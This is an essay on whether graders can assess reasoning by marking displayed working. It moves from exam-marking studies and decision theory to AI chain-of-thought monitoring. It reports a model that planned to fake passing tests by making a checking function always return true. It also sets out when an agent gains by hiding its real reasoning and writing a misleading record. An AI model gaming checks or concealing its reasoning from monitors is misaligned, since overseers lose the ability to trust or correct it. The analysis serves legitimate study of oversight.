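# Grading displayed reasoning and the regress of hidden scratch paper

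## Grading the working as well as the answer

An examiner marking a mathematics question can reward the final answer alone or both the answer and the candidate's written working. Many examiners reward both, because they care how a candidate thinks and the page is their only evidence of it. The scratch-paper regress is an argument that examiners cannot grade a candidate's thinking by marking the working. A candidate who knows that working earns marks has a reason to write whatever earns them and do the real thinking elsewhere. If the examiner starts marking the work done there too, the candidate can move the thinking again. The argument belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents choose when outcomes depend on their choices, and it applies to any agent, human or not, that is rewarded for the reasoning it shows.

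### One fraction, marked twice

Suppose the question is "simplify 16/64". Ruth divides the top and bottom by 16 and writes 1/4. Tom crosses out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which leaves a 1 over a 4, so he also writes 1/4. His method is invalid but happens to give the right answer here. An examiner who looks only at the answer has to give them the same mark, but one who also looks at the working can give Ruth full marks and Tom fewer.

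Examiners disagree widely about how much less credit to give. In *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades* (2011), Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft asked 202 educators and scientists to mark this same fraction from 0 to 5. When the student had written only 1/4, over 77% gave full marks. When the student had crossed out the sixes, 32% still gave full marks, more than 20% gave nothing, and the rest were spread almost evenly over the marks in between. The generous markers often commented that the answer was correct and that this was enough, while some of the strict ones called the correct answer a coincidence. So the markers disagreed about whether to grade the result or the method.

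Exam boards try to settle in advance how much the working counts by splitting the marks between method and answer. The English exam board AQA, in its *Notes and guidance* (2024) for teachers who want to mark as it does, awards a method mark for a correct method that could lead to a correct answer, and an accuracy mark for the answer that follows from it. A candidate who writes only the correct answer normally gets full marks, because the examiner takes the method as implied. If the question tells candidates to show their working, the same answer alone gets no marks.

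### Why examiners want working at all

The simplest reason to grade working is to give partial credit. An examiner who marks only answers gives the same mark to a candidate who slips in the last line and one who never understood the question. Pearson (2024), another exam board, gives its method marks for "knowing a method and attempting to apply it", so a candidate can earn them and still get the wrong answer. The University of Illinois' *Grading Rules* for physics exams allow a candidate who suspects a mistake but cannot find it to get partial credit just for explaining what seems wrong.

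Working is also evidence of understanding. The Illinois graders give no points for an answer without work or explanation. They say this is to confirm that the candidate understands and is not just guessing. This only helps if graders interpret the working correctly, and often they don't. In *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) interviewed 30 physics instructors, almost all of whom reported telling their students to show their reasoning. Each instructor marked two solutions with the correct final number. One had a detailed explanation of its steps and two errors that cancelled out; the other was a few equations with no explanation. Twelve instructors gave the explained solution the higher mark, thirteen gave it to the unexplained one, and five scored them equally.

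The researchers then closely analyzed the interviews with six of the instructors. Five of the six would take off marks only where they could point to a mistake or an ignored instruction, which is hard to do when a student explains nothing. Five of the six also tended to fill the gaps with correct physics of their own. One said that the student who had explained nothing had in mind "exactly what I had in mind". Students compare marks with their classmates, and Henderson and colleagues think this can lead them to believe that explaining their reasoning is dangerous. This is a small, ordinary example of the regress argument's assumption that people write what earns marks, whatever the instructor asked for.

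Tom's rule does not carry over to other fractions. Cancelling the fives in 25/75 gives 2/7, and cancelling the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9. When Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft showed their graders all three fractions, almost 86% gave the student with three correct answers the full 15 points, and a similar share gave the student who cancelled digits 5 or fewer. An examiner can therefore learn a good deal about a candidate's method by asking more questions, without reading any working. This is easy to do with fractions but works poorly for long problems or a broad syllabus, where there is no time for many questions on each point.

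Even when there are many questions, a run of right answers can mislead. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old who was moving quickly through a course built on constant testing. His teacher thought he was one of her best mathematics pupils and assumed he could not have got so far without understanding the subject. But he had made up his own rules for fractions and decimals and was passing the tests with them.

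A method can also be valid but not worth much. In *Not all equals are equal* (2019), Woodcock imagines students adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A student who does all 99 additions in order and gets 5050 would usually receive full marks. A student who pairs the numbers but slips and gets 5000 would receive only partial marks, although pairing would work just as well for the first million numbers and adding one by one would not.

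Woodcock has a little data on this from a university probability course. One tutorial problem could be solved by a long routine method or by a short one available to anyone who understood the system. Of the 24 students who used the routine method correctly, 75% later passed the final exam, compared with 87.5% of the 8 who tried the short method and got it wrong. Woodcock admits that eight students are too few to prove much, but the difference is in the direction an examiner who cares about method would expect.

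Giving marks for working, though, has the side effect of making written working worth marks in itself. Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft asked their graders to mark the three fractions again, with the instruction changed from "simplify the fractions" to "simplify the fractions and show all work". The students' answers were the same, so the graders had no new evidence about who could simplify a fraction. Almost 80% of them still lowered the mark of the student who had written three correct answers and no working, and almost 20% now gave that student less than the one who had cancelled digits and got two of the three wrong.

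### Working shown and working done

Suppose Tom notices this. In the next exam he cancels the sixes in his head to get 1/4, then works backwards from that answer to find that 64 is 4 times 16. He writes "divide top and bottom by 16", so his page is now identical to Ruth's.

The *displayed working* is the reasoning an agent hands in with its answer for the grader to read, which here is the line about dividing by 16. The *real reasoning* is the computation that determined both the displayed working and the answer. Ruth's was the division, and Tom's was the cancelling, followed by a search for a line that would look right above the answer. *Scratch paper* is any ungraded place where the agent can compute, including its own head. The *grader* is any person or program that turns what it sees of the agent into a reward. *Whole-output grading* is reward that depends on the displayed working and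 the answer together, and under it Ruth and Tom must get the same mark. Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* calls a problem fair when payoffs depend on what agents choose and not on how they arrive at the choice, and Ruth and Tom would get the same mark in any such problem.

Tom's trick does not always work. If he cancels the 5s in 25/75 to get 2/7 and then looks for valid working to put above it, he won't find any, and he may realise that his answer is wrong. Having to produce presentable working can therefore improve a candidate's answers even if the working isn't how he reached them. But the examiner is still wrong about how Tom got 1/4.

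Scratch work is common in real exams. In one University of Pennsylvania programming exam, the graders marked only the fronts of the pages, and candidates could use the backs for scratch work. Candidates also write outside the spaces they are given. Williamson (2025), in *How do candidates annotate items in paper-based maths and science exams*, examined scripts from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England usually take at sixteen, and counted how often candidates wrote or drew anything outside the spaces meant for answers and working. The rate was 40% over 47 questions, and 93% on one question about the perimeter of a shape. Some of these marks were only underlining, but others were calculations.

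An exam board can try to collect candidates' rough work. Cambridge International, in *Can students have extra paper for rough work in the exam*, strongly discourages rough paper and wants candidates to write everything inside the exam paper, so that examiners can consider their full thinking. But anything examiners consider in the marking is displayed working by definition, however rough it looks. Without rough paper, a candidate who wants to hide some reasoning can still do it mentally.

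The same distinction applies to language models. A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes while working towards its answer. Developers who train a model by rewarding correct final answers face almost exactly the same problem as with Tom's sixes. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) notes that a model can get to the right answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors", which is an argument for grading the reasoning too.

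However, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, point out that a chain of thought can be easy to check and have no causal link to the answer, or can determine the answer while leaving out steps a reader would need to check it. They measured the causal link by cutting the chain short at successive points and making the model answer at once. After they trained a small model on 40 kinds of task, rewarding only the final answer, the link was close to zero on 18 of them, which means the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any reasoning.

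A model could often learn these tasks just as well without written reasoning, so the figure should not be generalized to hard problems. It does show that displayed working can differ from real reasoning even when nobody is grading the working. The regress argument concerns only one cause of this gap, the incentive that grading creates.

### The argument and two replies

The informal argument is that a grader who rewards displayed working rewards whatever looks like good working to that grader. An agent that wants the reward therefore has a reason to do its real reasoning on scratch paper and hand in the working that scores best. The grader can collect and grade the scratch paper too, but it then becomes more displayed working, and the agent has the same reason to move its real reasoning somewhere ungraded. The agent can repeat this step at every level, so grading only changes where the real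 reasoning happens and never catches it.

Ruth is an awkward example here because her real reasoning would earn full marks, so she gains nothing by hiding it. An agent has an incentive to hide its reasoning when the reasoning that suits it differs from the reasoning that earns marks, and a careful version of the argument must include this condition among its premises.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. It is reconstructed from scattered remarks, the closest of which are about training AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter on AI, warns developers to train a model only on its final output, and never on the method behind the output or on the technique they use to inspect that method, because such training teaches the model to defeat the inspection. The essay *Deep deceptiveness* traces the problem to the model's situation. If deceiving people serves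 a model's aims, that remains true even after the developers have trained away every visible hint of deception. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* disagrees with a blanket ban, arguing that some training on a model's internal workings is acceptable. Mowshowitz's warning requires only that the model move its reasoning once, from a place the grader marks to a place it doesn't. The regress adds that the agent can always make another such move, and the two main replies dispute that it always can.

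One reply is that an agent can do only so much reasoning out of the grader's sight. A bounded agent has limited time, memory or number of steps, and thinking uses these resources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* observes that every agent with a body is bounded in this way. People are bounded quite tightly, since psychologists put the span of human short-term memory at about seven items, or perhaps as few as four. An agent's *hidden capacity* is the amount it can compute without leaving anything the grader reads. Tom can cancel two sixes in his head, but he could not construct a three-page proof there and then compose a different one for the examiner. If the question is hard enough, he will have to do some of his real reasoning where the examiner can read it.

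Woodcock considers a related device, a time limit so tight that only a candidate who sees the short way through a problem could finish, but notes that candidates may guess instead. Such limits help the grader only on questions where the agent cannot earn the marks without the reasoning they were meant to make it show.

The other reply is that somebody can observe the hidden thinking. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts in, so its thinking is a physical event that takes time, uses energy and may leave traces others can detect. Tom does his unwritten thinking in the exam room, where an invigilator might notice that he paused for a long time before writing a line that Ruth wrote at once. On this view, no place is inherently hidden, and "unmarked" means only that nobody has looked there yet.

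A defender of the regress will answer that Tom will learn not to pause if pausing loses him marks, and that the invigilator has only added one more thing for him to perform. Whether they are right depends on how well an agent can control the traces its thinking leaves, and on whether the grader has to base marks on everything it observes.

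## Grading the text and grading the thinking behind it

If the invigilator notices Tom's long pause and tells the examiner, the examiner still has to decide what the marks are for. Tom has earned them if they are for sound working on the page, but not if they are for dividing by 16, since the page is only evidence that he did so. Most examiners never have to choose, because most candidates who write down a division have done one. But the regress argument is a problem only for an examiner who wants to grade the division itself.

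Tom chooses both the line of working and the answer for any reason he likes, but he does not hand in the process that led to them. A reward can depend on the text or on the process, and decision theorists have a definition that separates these two cases.

### Fair problems and the alphabetical chooser

Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if payoffs can depend on agents' choices and policies, but not directly on the algorithm behind them. A policy is an agent's full set of responses, including what it would do in situations that never come up. If someone pays $10 to any agent that chooses X and nothing to any agent that chooses Y, the problem is fair, because the agent's reason for choosing X doesn't affect the payoff. In Yudkowsky's unfair example, the payer gives $10 only to an agent that chose X because it always picks the option that comes first alphabetically, so an agent that chose X because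 it wanted the $10 gets nothing.

As a test, this says that for any two agents A and B:

if output(A) = output(B), then reward(A) = reward(B).

Whole-output grading always passes the test, because the mark scheme gives each pair of working and answer a single number. This is true of any mark scheme, even one that rewards neat handwriting. Grading real reasoning fails the test if two processes that deserve different marks can produce the same page, as Ruth's and Tom's do. To give Ruth a higher mark, the examiner would have to use something that neither of them handed in.

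"Fair" is a technical term here, and many teachers would call it unjust to give Tom as many marks as Ruth. Decision theorists need the term because they compare ways of choosing by how well agents do with them, and that comparison is worthless on a problem that rewards agents simply for choosing in a particular way. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that always picking the alphabetically first option is a terrible rule in most situations but wins if a predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow it, which doesn't make it a good rule. Their theory tells an agent to ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, and they limit their claim that the theory does at least as well as its rivals to fair problems.

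Because the definition includes policies, if the examiner could reliably predict what Tom would write for every fraction in the syllabus, she could mark him on that as well as on his page, and the exam would still be fair. Suppose a third candidate, Nadia, has memorised the simplest form of every fraction in the syllabus, along with a line of standard working for each. Her page would match Ruth's on every question the examiner could set, so no fair exam on that syllabus could give them different marks, even though Nadia, unlike Ruth, cannot simplify fractions.

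### Rewards that come before the choice

The definition is harder to apply when the payer acts first. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box B alone or both B and a transparent box A containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. Agents who take only B will average $990,000, and agents who take both will average $11,000. But B's contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking B alone. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, therefore recommends taking both.

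Some causal decision theorists explain their poor results by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, much as the alphabetical payer does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor cares only about what agents will take, not how they decide. They argue that agents can choose what they do, even if they can't choose which decision procedure they run. Their reply holds for the usual version of Newcomb's problem. In Nozick's original version, however, the payout depends partly on how the agent decides, because the predictor also leaves B empty for anyone it expects to toss a coin. An agent whose coin told her to take only B would get nothing, while an agent who reasoned her way to the same choice would probably get the million.

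Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that this notion of fairness is tailored to the theory it supports. Causal decision theorists can agree that payoffs should depend on the agent's behaviour and still call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz sees no independent standard that would settle the matter. Philosophers also still disagree about the right choice. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), for example, defends taking both boxes in the standard problem.

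This dispute hardly matters for ordinary exams. The examiner reads the page after the candidate has written it, so nothing that affects the mark is settled in advance, and a causal decision theorist has no reason to object. Schwarz's objection matters for graders who reward agents for what the graders expect the agents to do.

A mark scheme can also pass the test and still target one way of thinking. *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a predictor who simulates an agent on the problem she is about to set. The simulated agent runs timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. If it takes only box B, she puts $1,000,000 in that box. Real agents who run the theory reason that their choice will match the simulation's, so they take only B and get $1,000,000. Everyone else can work out that B is full, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The payoff depends only on which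 boxes an agent takes, yet one group of agents does worse because of how they think. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, in which someone punishes anyone who acts as a copy of a particular agent would. They find it intuitively unfair but say they don't know how to define fairness in a way that excludes it.

Examiners do something like this when they choose questions. An examiner who knows that students who cancel digits will turn 25/75 into 2/7 can set that fraction to catch them. This is fair, since anyone who writes 2/7 loses the marks, but it works only while cancelling digits produces different written work from simplifying correctly. Once Tom learns which fractions his trick gets wrong, the examiner can again no longer tell his page from that of a student who simplifies correctly.

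### A prize for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes what amounts to a grader who can see the process and reward it directly. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check then whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten the next morning, and you can keep it even if you never drink the toxin.

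The money is harder to get than it sounds. If you plan to take the money and skip the toxin, you don't intend to drink it, and the scanner will show that. You might decide that you really will have to drink it, since the money is well worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't change that. You will have no reason to drink, and you already know this. If you plan to intend it tonight and change your mind tomorrow, Kavka says, you have at most an intention to intend.

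His character then looks for outside help. You could sign away your savings to a political party you hate if you fail to drink, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Either would give you a reason to drink, but the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. A promise to yourself would help only if you never broke such promises. You can't check whether past winners were the people who drank, because you are the first person to get the offer. Finally you grit your teeth and mutter "I will drink that toxin" until midnight.

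Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act. The prize gives you a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin, but the intention needs a reason to drink it, and you have none. He compares this to belief, where evidence prevents people from believing whatever they like. Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, notes that most commentators have asked whether the intention would be rational, and thinks the puzzle raises harder questions about what intending is. Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria*, argues that if an agent includes its own present and future decisions in its picture of the situation, it can be rational to drink the toxin, and to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, without any strange causation. An agent who accepted this could intend to drink, and so win the prize, because it would expect to go through with it.

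Whether the billionaire's offer is fair depends on what the scanner detects. If it predicted whether you would drink the toxin, the offer would be very close to Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably count it as fair. But Kavka's scanner detects whether you intend to drink it, and you are free to change your mind later. Two people who both leave the toxin untouched can get different amounts, even if neither displayed anything to anyone, because at midnight one sincerely intended to drink it and then reconsidered in the morning. The offer fails the fairness test because the billionaire is paying for a state of mind.

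With the alphabetical payer's offer, as with the billionaire's, wanting the money is the wrong reason. An agent that picks X for the $10 gets nothing, and an agent whose only reason to intend to drink is the million can't form the intention. Most school mathematics isn't like this. If an examiner with a scanner offered Tom marks for dividing by 16, he could do it, and it wouldn't matter that he did it for the marks. But graders sometimes want a candidate to accept a conclusion because the argument for it is good, and marks are no evidence that an argument is good. Even a grader who could read minds might have trouble using marks to get a candidate to reason that way.

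In Kavka's story, a billionaire pays people for intending to drink a toxin. Muttering about it earns them nothing, because the scanner detects only the intention itself. Without a scanner, the billionaire could only pay people for saying they intended to drink, and everyone would say so. An examiner who wants real reasoning but has only the page is in much the same position.

### When the agent can out-think the predictor

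In Gary Drescher's problem Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor has no preference about the agent's reasons, but the agent's way of thinking still affects what it gets. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, except that the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what she did. It then treats the contents of box B as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't reproduce the agent's long computation, but she can foresee its outcome in general terms, so she leaves B empty.

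*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version in which both players are programs that search for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to the highest payoff, then the next highest, and so on, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills box B only if it proves that the agent will take B alone. The programs differ in how long they can search and in which axioms they use. One set of axioms is Peano arithmetic, which covers the whole numbers. The other is the set theory ZFC, which is stronger and can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

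| | Agent | Predictor | Agent's choice | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has more time | Peano arithmetic, proofs of any length | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Agent has less time | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | Peano arithmetic, proofs of any length | Only B | $1,000,000 |

With unlimited time, the agent can check everything the predictor did. Whether B is full or empty, it finds a proof that taking both boxes gives the larger amount, and the predictor has a short proof that this will happen. With limited time, the agent can't retrace the predictor's search, but its stronger axioms let it prove that the predictor will predict its choice correctly. It can then prove that taking only B leads to $1,000,000, so it takes only B. It ends up $999,000 richer than it would with unlimited time, partly because it has less time to think and partly because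 its axioms changed.

This problem fails the test used to argue that Newcomb's problem is fair, which is that the predictor responds only to the decision. Here she can respond only to decisions she is able to work out. Two agents might both take only B, one after a short calculation and the other after a calculation so complicated that no proof within the predictor's limit settles how it ends. She fills B for the first agent. She finds no proof for the second and leaves B empty, so that agent gets nothing despite making the same choice.

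Decision theorists debating this online disagree about whether to set the problem aside as unfair. One side suspects that an agent built to do well here would have to do badly elsewhere, as an alphabetical chooser does. The other side answers that nobody has shown this. Agent Simulates Predictor looks solvable, since an agent might notice that thinking for too long will cost it the million and act on a shorter line of reasoning. By contrast, nobody who chooses for the money can win the alphabetical payer's $10. On this view, a good decision theory should handle the problem, and there is little point in defining fair problems to exclude it. Another suggestion is to imagine a long series of such problems, with a predictor who learns from the agent's earlier choices. She would then respond to its record without needing to follow its calculations, so only its policy would matter.

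The problem also resembles real bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A player who knows that the other is an excellent predictor can write 9. The other player foresees this and writes 1, because any other number would earn nothing. The better predictor gets $1 and the weaker one gets $9, and calling the game unfair would not help the better predictor.

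Agent Simulates Predictor is relevant to grading because it rewards reasoning that is easy to follow. The alphabetical payer insists on one particular reason, while this predictor will pay for any reasoning that leads to taking one box, as long as she can tell where it leads. If an examiner could apply such a rule to a candidate's thinking, the candidate would have a reason to think simply. Refusing marks for written working she can't follow only gives the candidate a reason to write simply, and Tom's line about dividing by 16 is as easy to follow as Ruth's.

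### The page as a substitute

An examiner who wants good reasoning but can mark only the page has to use the page as a substitute measure, and the best she can do is give each page a mark that reflects the reasoning usually behind it. Suppose 100 candidates write "divide top and bottom by 16", and 95 of them really did divide. Giving that page full marks is sensible, with an error rate of 5%. Now suppose 25 candidates who cancel digits learn that the line earns marks and start writing it too.

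Only 95 of the 125 pages that now include the line (76%) come from a real division. The page and its mark are the same as before, but the page is now weaker evidence that the division was done.

The examiner could lower the mark for that page, but Ruth would lose marks too, because the fairness test ties her mark to Tom's. If the examiner also collected rough work, she would only have a larger substitute for the thinking, and according to the regress argument the same is true of anything else she adds. Whether the argument is right depends on premises about what the agent wants and how much it can hide. A grader who could read the agent's mechanism directly would not need the substitute.

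### When the text is all that matters

Some graders need to assess only the text, so the regress does not arise for them. A mathematician who needs to know whether a theorem is true can read a proof line by line. If each line follows from the ones before, the theorem is true, whether the author found the proof by insight, by luck or by copying it from a friend. Similarly, the programs in the formal version of Agent Simulates Predictor act on any valid proof they find, however the search came across it.

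Even Tom's page is a valid proof that 16/64 equals 1/4, and someone who only wanted to know the value of 16/64 could rely on it. The examiner can't, because she wants to know what Tom will do with the next fraction, and a valid proof for this one is only weak evidence of that.

This objection limits the regress argument more than it refutes it. It removes the cases in which a reader can check everything that matters on the page, which include much of mathematics but not most written reasoning. Suppose an adviser recommends an investment and gives five reasons, all of them true and relevant. A client can check each one and still be misled, because the adviser knowingly left out a sixth fact that pointed the other way. An omitted fact can undermine the adviser's recommendation, though it could not make a validly proved theorem false. To suspect that anything was missing, the client would have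 to know something about how the adviser reached the recommendation.

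## The regress argument, premise by premise

A client who suspects that an adviser left something out could ask to see the notes, and pay less if they look bad. An adviser who expects this has a reason to keep a second, hidden set. According to the informal argument, the same thing will happen with whatever the client asks for next. That claim depends on several assumptions, which are easier to see in a small model.

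### The model and its premises

An agent submits displayed working *w* and an answer *a*. The grader gives a reward S(*w*, *a*) that depends only on those two things. The agent's real reasoning *r* determines both of them and takes time and effort, measured by c(*r*), so the agent tries to maximize S(*w*, *a*) − c(*r*). The working is a *true record* if the steps it describes are the ones that led the agent to its answer.

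An agent that conceals its reasoning has to do two things out of sight, as Tom did with 16/64. It has to settle the answer and compose some working to go above it.

We can number the places where reasoning can happen or appear. The answer is level 0, the displayed working is level 1, a sheet of rough paper is level 2 and the candidate's head is level 3. Each place keeps its number, so the rough sheet stays at level 2 even if the examiner starts marking it and it becomes part of the displayed working. An examiner grades up to level 0 by marking only the answer, and up to level 1 by marking the displayed working as well.

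Suppose the grader grades every level up to *n*, where *n* is at least 1. The argument needs four premises:

1. *Mismatch.* The record that earns the most is not a true record of the reasoning that suits the agent best.
2. *Independence.* The agent can write that record without having reasoned in the way it describes.
3. *Room.* The next level up, which the grader doesn't grade, has space for the real reasoning and for composing the record, and using it costs the agent less than it gains.
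4. *Repetition.* If the grader starts grading that level too, mismatch, independence and room all hold again for the level after it.

Mismatches are easy to find in practice. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a language model that was supposed to fix code. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that a genuine solution would be "Hard" and that it could "fudge" the tests by making a checking function always return true. The chain of thought candidly recorded a bad plan, and a grader marking the reasoning would have given it a very low mark.

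### A worked example

Suppose Tom's next paper asks which of four shapes on a grid has the largest area. The answer is worth 10 marks and the working another 10, and the examiner scores them separately. If Tom picks a shape by eye, he is right nine times out of ten, which earns him 9 marks on average. The textbook method is to calculate all four areas and compare them, but Tom makes arithmetic slips and is right only six times out of ten. He also finds the method tedious, and would give up 5 marks to avoid it.

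If the student writes that he judged by eye, he gets 2 marks for working. If he uses the textbook method, he gets all 10 even if he makes slips, because the examiner is marking the method. He can also judge by eye and write out the textbook method as though he had used it. This takes less care than working out the areas, so the effort counts as only 3.

| What Tom does | Answer | Working | Effort | Total |
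|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses and says so | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Uses the textbook method | 6 | 10 | −5 | 11 |
| Guesses privately and writes up the textbook method | 9 | 10 | −3 | 16 |

The honest options tie at 11, and faking beats them by 5. Faking would still be Tom's best choice if the write-up took less than 8 off his total.

The examiner might give marks for working only if it leads to the answer on the page. This makes no difference, because Tom knows which shape has to come out largest and can adjust a figure until it does. If she checked every figure, she would catch some of these adjustments, but she would also penalize a sincere Tom for his slips.

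She might also make the working worth more. Say it is worth W marks instead of 10, and an honest guess still earns a fifth of them. Tom's totals are then:

- guessing and saying so: 9 + 0.2W
- using the textbook method: 6 + W − 5 = W + 1
- guessing and writing up the method: 9 + W − 3 = W + 6

The sincere page and the faked page earn the same marks for working whatever W is, so faking stays 5 ahead. But if W is below 3.75, faking isn't worth the effort, and Tom does best by admitting that he guessed.

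So far, Tom has guessed on the rough sheet, by sketching the shapes and circling one. Now the examiner collects the rough sheets and marks them together with the page, out of the same 10 marks. The circled shape shows that Tom guessed, so his mark for working drops to 2 and his total falls to 9 + 2 − 3 = 8. This is worse than either honest option, so grading the rough sheet seems to have worked.

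But suppose Tom can judge the shapes equally well in his head. He leaves the rough sheet blank and writes up the textbook method as before. His total is again 9 + 10 − 3 = 16. The examiner has more paper to mark and still doesn't know how Tom chose. Tom can still guess when the rough sheet is marked because judging four shapes takes very little hidden capacity, which is not true of all reasoning.

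### The induction

To turn Tom's exam into a general argument, let P(*n*) be the claim that mismatch, independence and room all hold when the grader grades every level up to *n*. Whenever P(*n*) is true, the agent gains by concealing its work, because some false record scores higher than a true one, the agent can write that record, and it has somewhere to do the work unseen.

P(1) is true in Tom's exam. Repetition is the claim that if P(*n*) is true, then so is P(*n* + 1). By induction, P(*n*) is true for every *n* from 1 upwards, so concealment is advantageous no matter how many levels the grader grades.

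The derivation is valid, but it assumes that Tom always has a further level in which to hide his reasoning, and the exam has only four. If the examiner could read heads as well as rough sheets, Tom would need a level 4, and it isn't obvious what that would be. Perhaps her scanner covers only part of his brain, or misses habits he isn't aware of. If it misses nothing, the induction stops, and concealment works only against an examiner who reads no further than the rough sheet.

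The opposite case, in which nobody can ever read a candidate's thoughts, isn't really a regress either. Tom can guess in his head from the start and never has to move his guessing anywhere else. A skeptic about grading who believes that thoughts are permanently private needs only this one step. The regress is an argument against a more optimistic grader, who thinks she can always inspect one more level.

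In *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas*, Wieland analyzes arguments like this using the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guardians. You hire a guardian to watch someone you don't trust. You can't trust the guardian either, so you first have to hire a second guardian to watch the first, and so on. Wieland shows that this chain can support two different conclusions. One is that hiring guardians never gets anybody guarded. The other is that one of the claims that produced the chain must be false, which requires an additional fact that makes an endless chain impossible, for example that there are only 19 guardians in the world.

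The scratch-paper regress can also either continue or stop, depending on facts about the agent that the premises alone can't settle. If there is always another ungraded level with enough room, grading one level after another never produces a true record. If the agent has a limited number of places to think, the repetition premise is false for the last of them.

Regress arguments also depend on what the person wanted. The philosopher David Armstrong compared someone stuck in a regress to a man who presses down a bulge in a carpet, only for it to come up somewhere else. In *Filling a Typical Gap in a Regress Argument*, Wieland (2011) points out that the man has succeeded if he only wanted to get rid of the first bulge. He has failed only if he wanted something more, such as solving the problem without shifting it elsewhere. He also needs some reason for wanting that.

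Tom's examiner wants him to use the textbook method, and he is no closer to using it when he guesses in his head than when he guesses on paper. She therefore has a good reason to object to the problem being shifted, whereas an examiner who only wanted guesses kept off the rough sheets would have got what she wanted. Wieland mentions that the man could also stop pressing and buy a smaller carpet. For the examiner, the equivalent is to give Tom less room to think unseen, instead of trying to read more of his hidden thinking.

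The fault exists as soon as she grades the working, because Tom gets full marks for a method he didn't use. She doesn't need an infinite series to see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes regresses that are themselves the objection from regresses that reveal some other fault, and this regress is of the second kind. Its later levels matter only because they rule out the obvious repair.

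### Where the premises fail

Mismatch is false for Ruth because the method she prefers earns full marks. It would also be false for Tom if the examiner gave all 10 marks for working to anyone who honestly described how they got their answer. But she sees only the page, so the closest she can come is to give 10 marks to every description. Admitting the guess is then worth 19 to Tom, faking is worth 16 and the textbook method is worth 11, so he tells the truth but has even less reason to learn the method.

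A grader can pay for honesty more precisely when the facts will later check what the agent reported. Suppose the examiner asks Tom for the probability *p* that he has picked the right shape. She deducts (1 − *p*)² marks if he has and *p*² if he hasn't. If his real confidence is *q*, he expects to lose

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and this is smallest when *p* = *q*. A Tom who is 90% sure does best by writing 0.9. No amount of hidden thinking lets him do better by misreporting his confidence, so there is nothing for a regress to work on. However, this makes him honest only about how sure he is. He would write the same 0.9 if he had reached that confidence by arithmetic or by consulting a horoscope.

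Independence fails for a candidate who knows only one method. If a student has only learned to find areas by counting squares, any sensible working she writes will describe counting squares, because she has no other method to describe. The examiner can trust her working even if she would lie for marks. But the course is meant to teach her the textbook method, and once she knows it well enough to write it out, the examiner can no longer trust her working for this reason.

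Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* describes an arguer whose conclusion is completely independent of the written reasons for it. Two people own sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and they bid for the services of a clever arguer. The arguer takes the higher bid, writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet, then fills in the reasons above it, leaving out every sign that favours box A. The conclusion is evidence of who paid more, and nothing the arguer writes above it can change that. An honest inquirer who wrote down all the signs first and then worked out a probability might produce some of the same sentences, but those sentences would have affected the conclusion.

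Most candidates are somewhere between the student who can only count squares and the clever arguer. Anyone who fakes the textbook method must know roughly how it works, so even Tom's false page is evidence that he has seen the method, though not that he used it.

Room fails when an exam leaves no room for hidden reasoning. Suppose Tom has to talk through the question aloud from the moment he sees it, at a pace that leaves no time to guess first and invent an explanation afterwards. He can no longer fake the working, so he has only the two honest options, which tie at 11. If the examiner makes the working worth even slightly more than 10, the textbook method scores higher, because W + 1 is greater than 9 + 0.2W whenever W is above 10. So without hidden room, grading the working has the effect examiners want. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026),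 from an industry body for AI developers, relies on a similar limit, which is that standard models can't do long sequences of reasoning without using the chain of thought.

The agent needs enough hidden room both to guess an answer and to invent a convincing method for it, and a candidate may have enough for only one. Someone who can guess in a second but needs five minutes to invent the method can be graded safely if she has to start writing at once.

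Repetition can fail even when the other premises hold at first, because the next level may have less room for working. A candidate who multiplies two six-digit numbers on a rough sheet probably can't do it in her head, so once the examiner marks the sheet, she has no unmarked place to do the calculation. A grader could also try to ensure that there is no next level.

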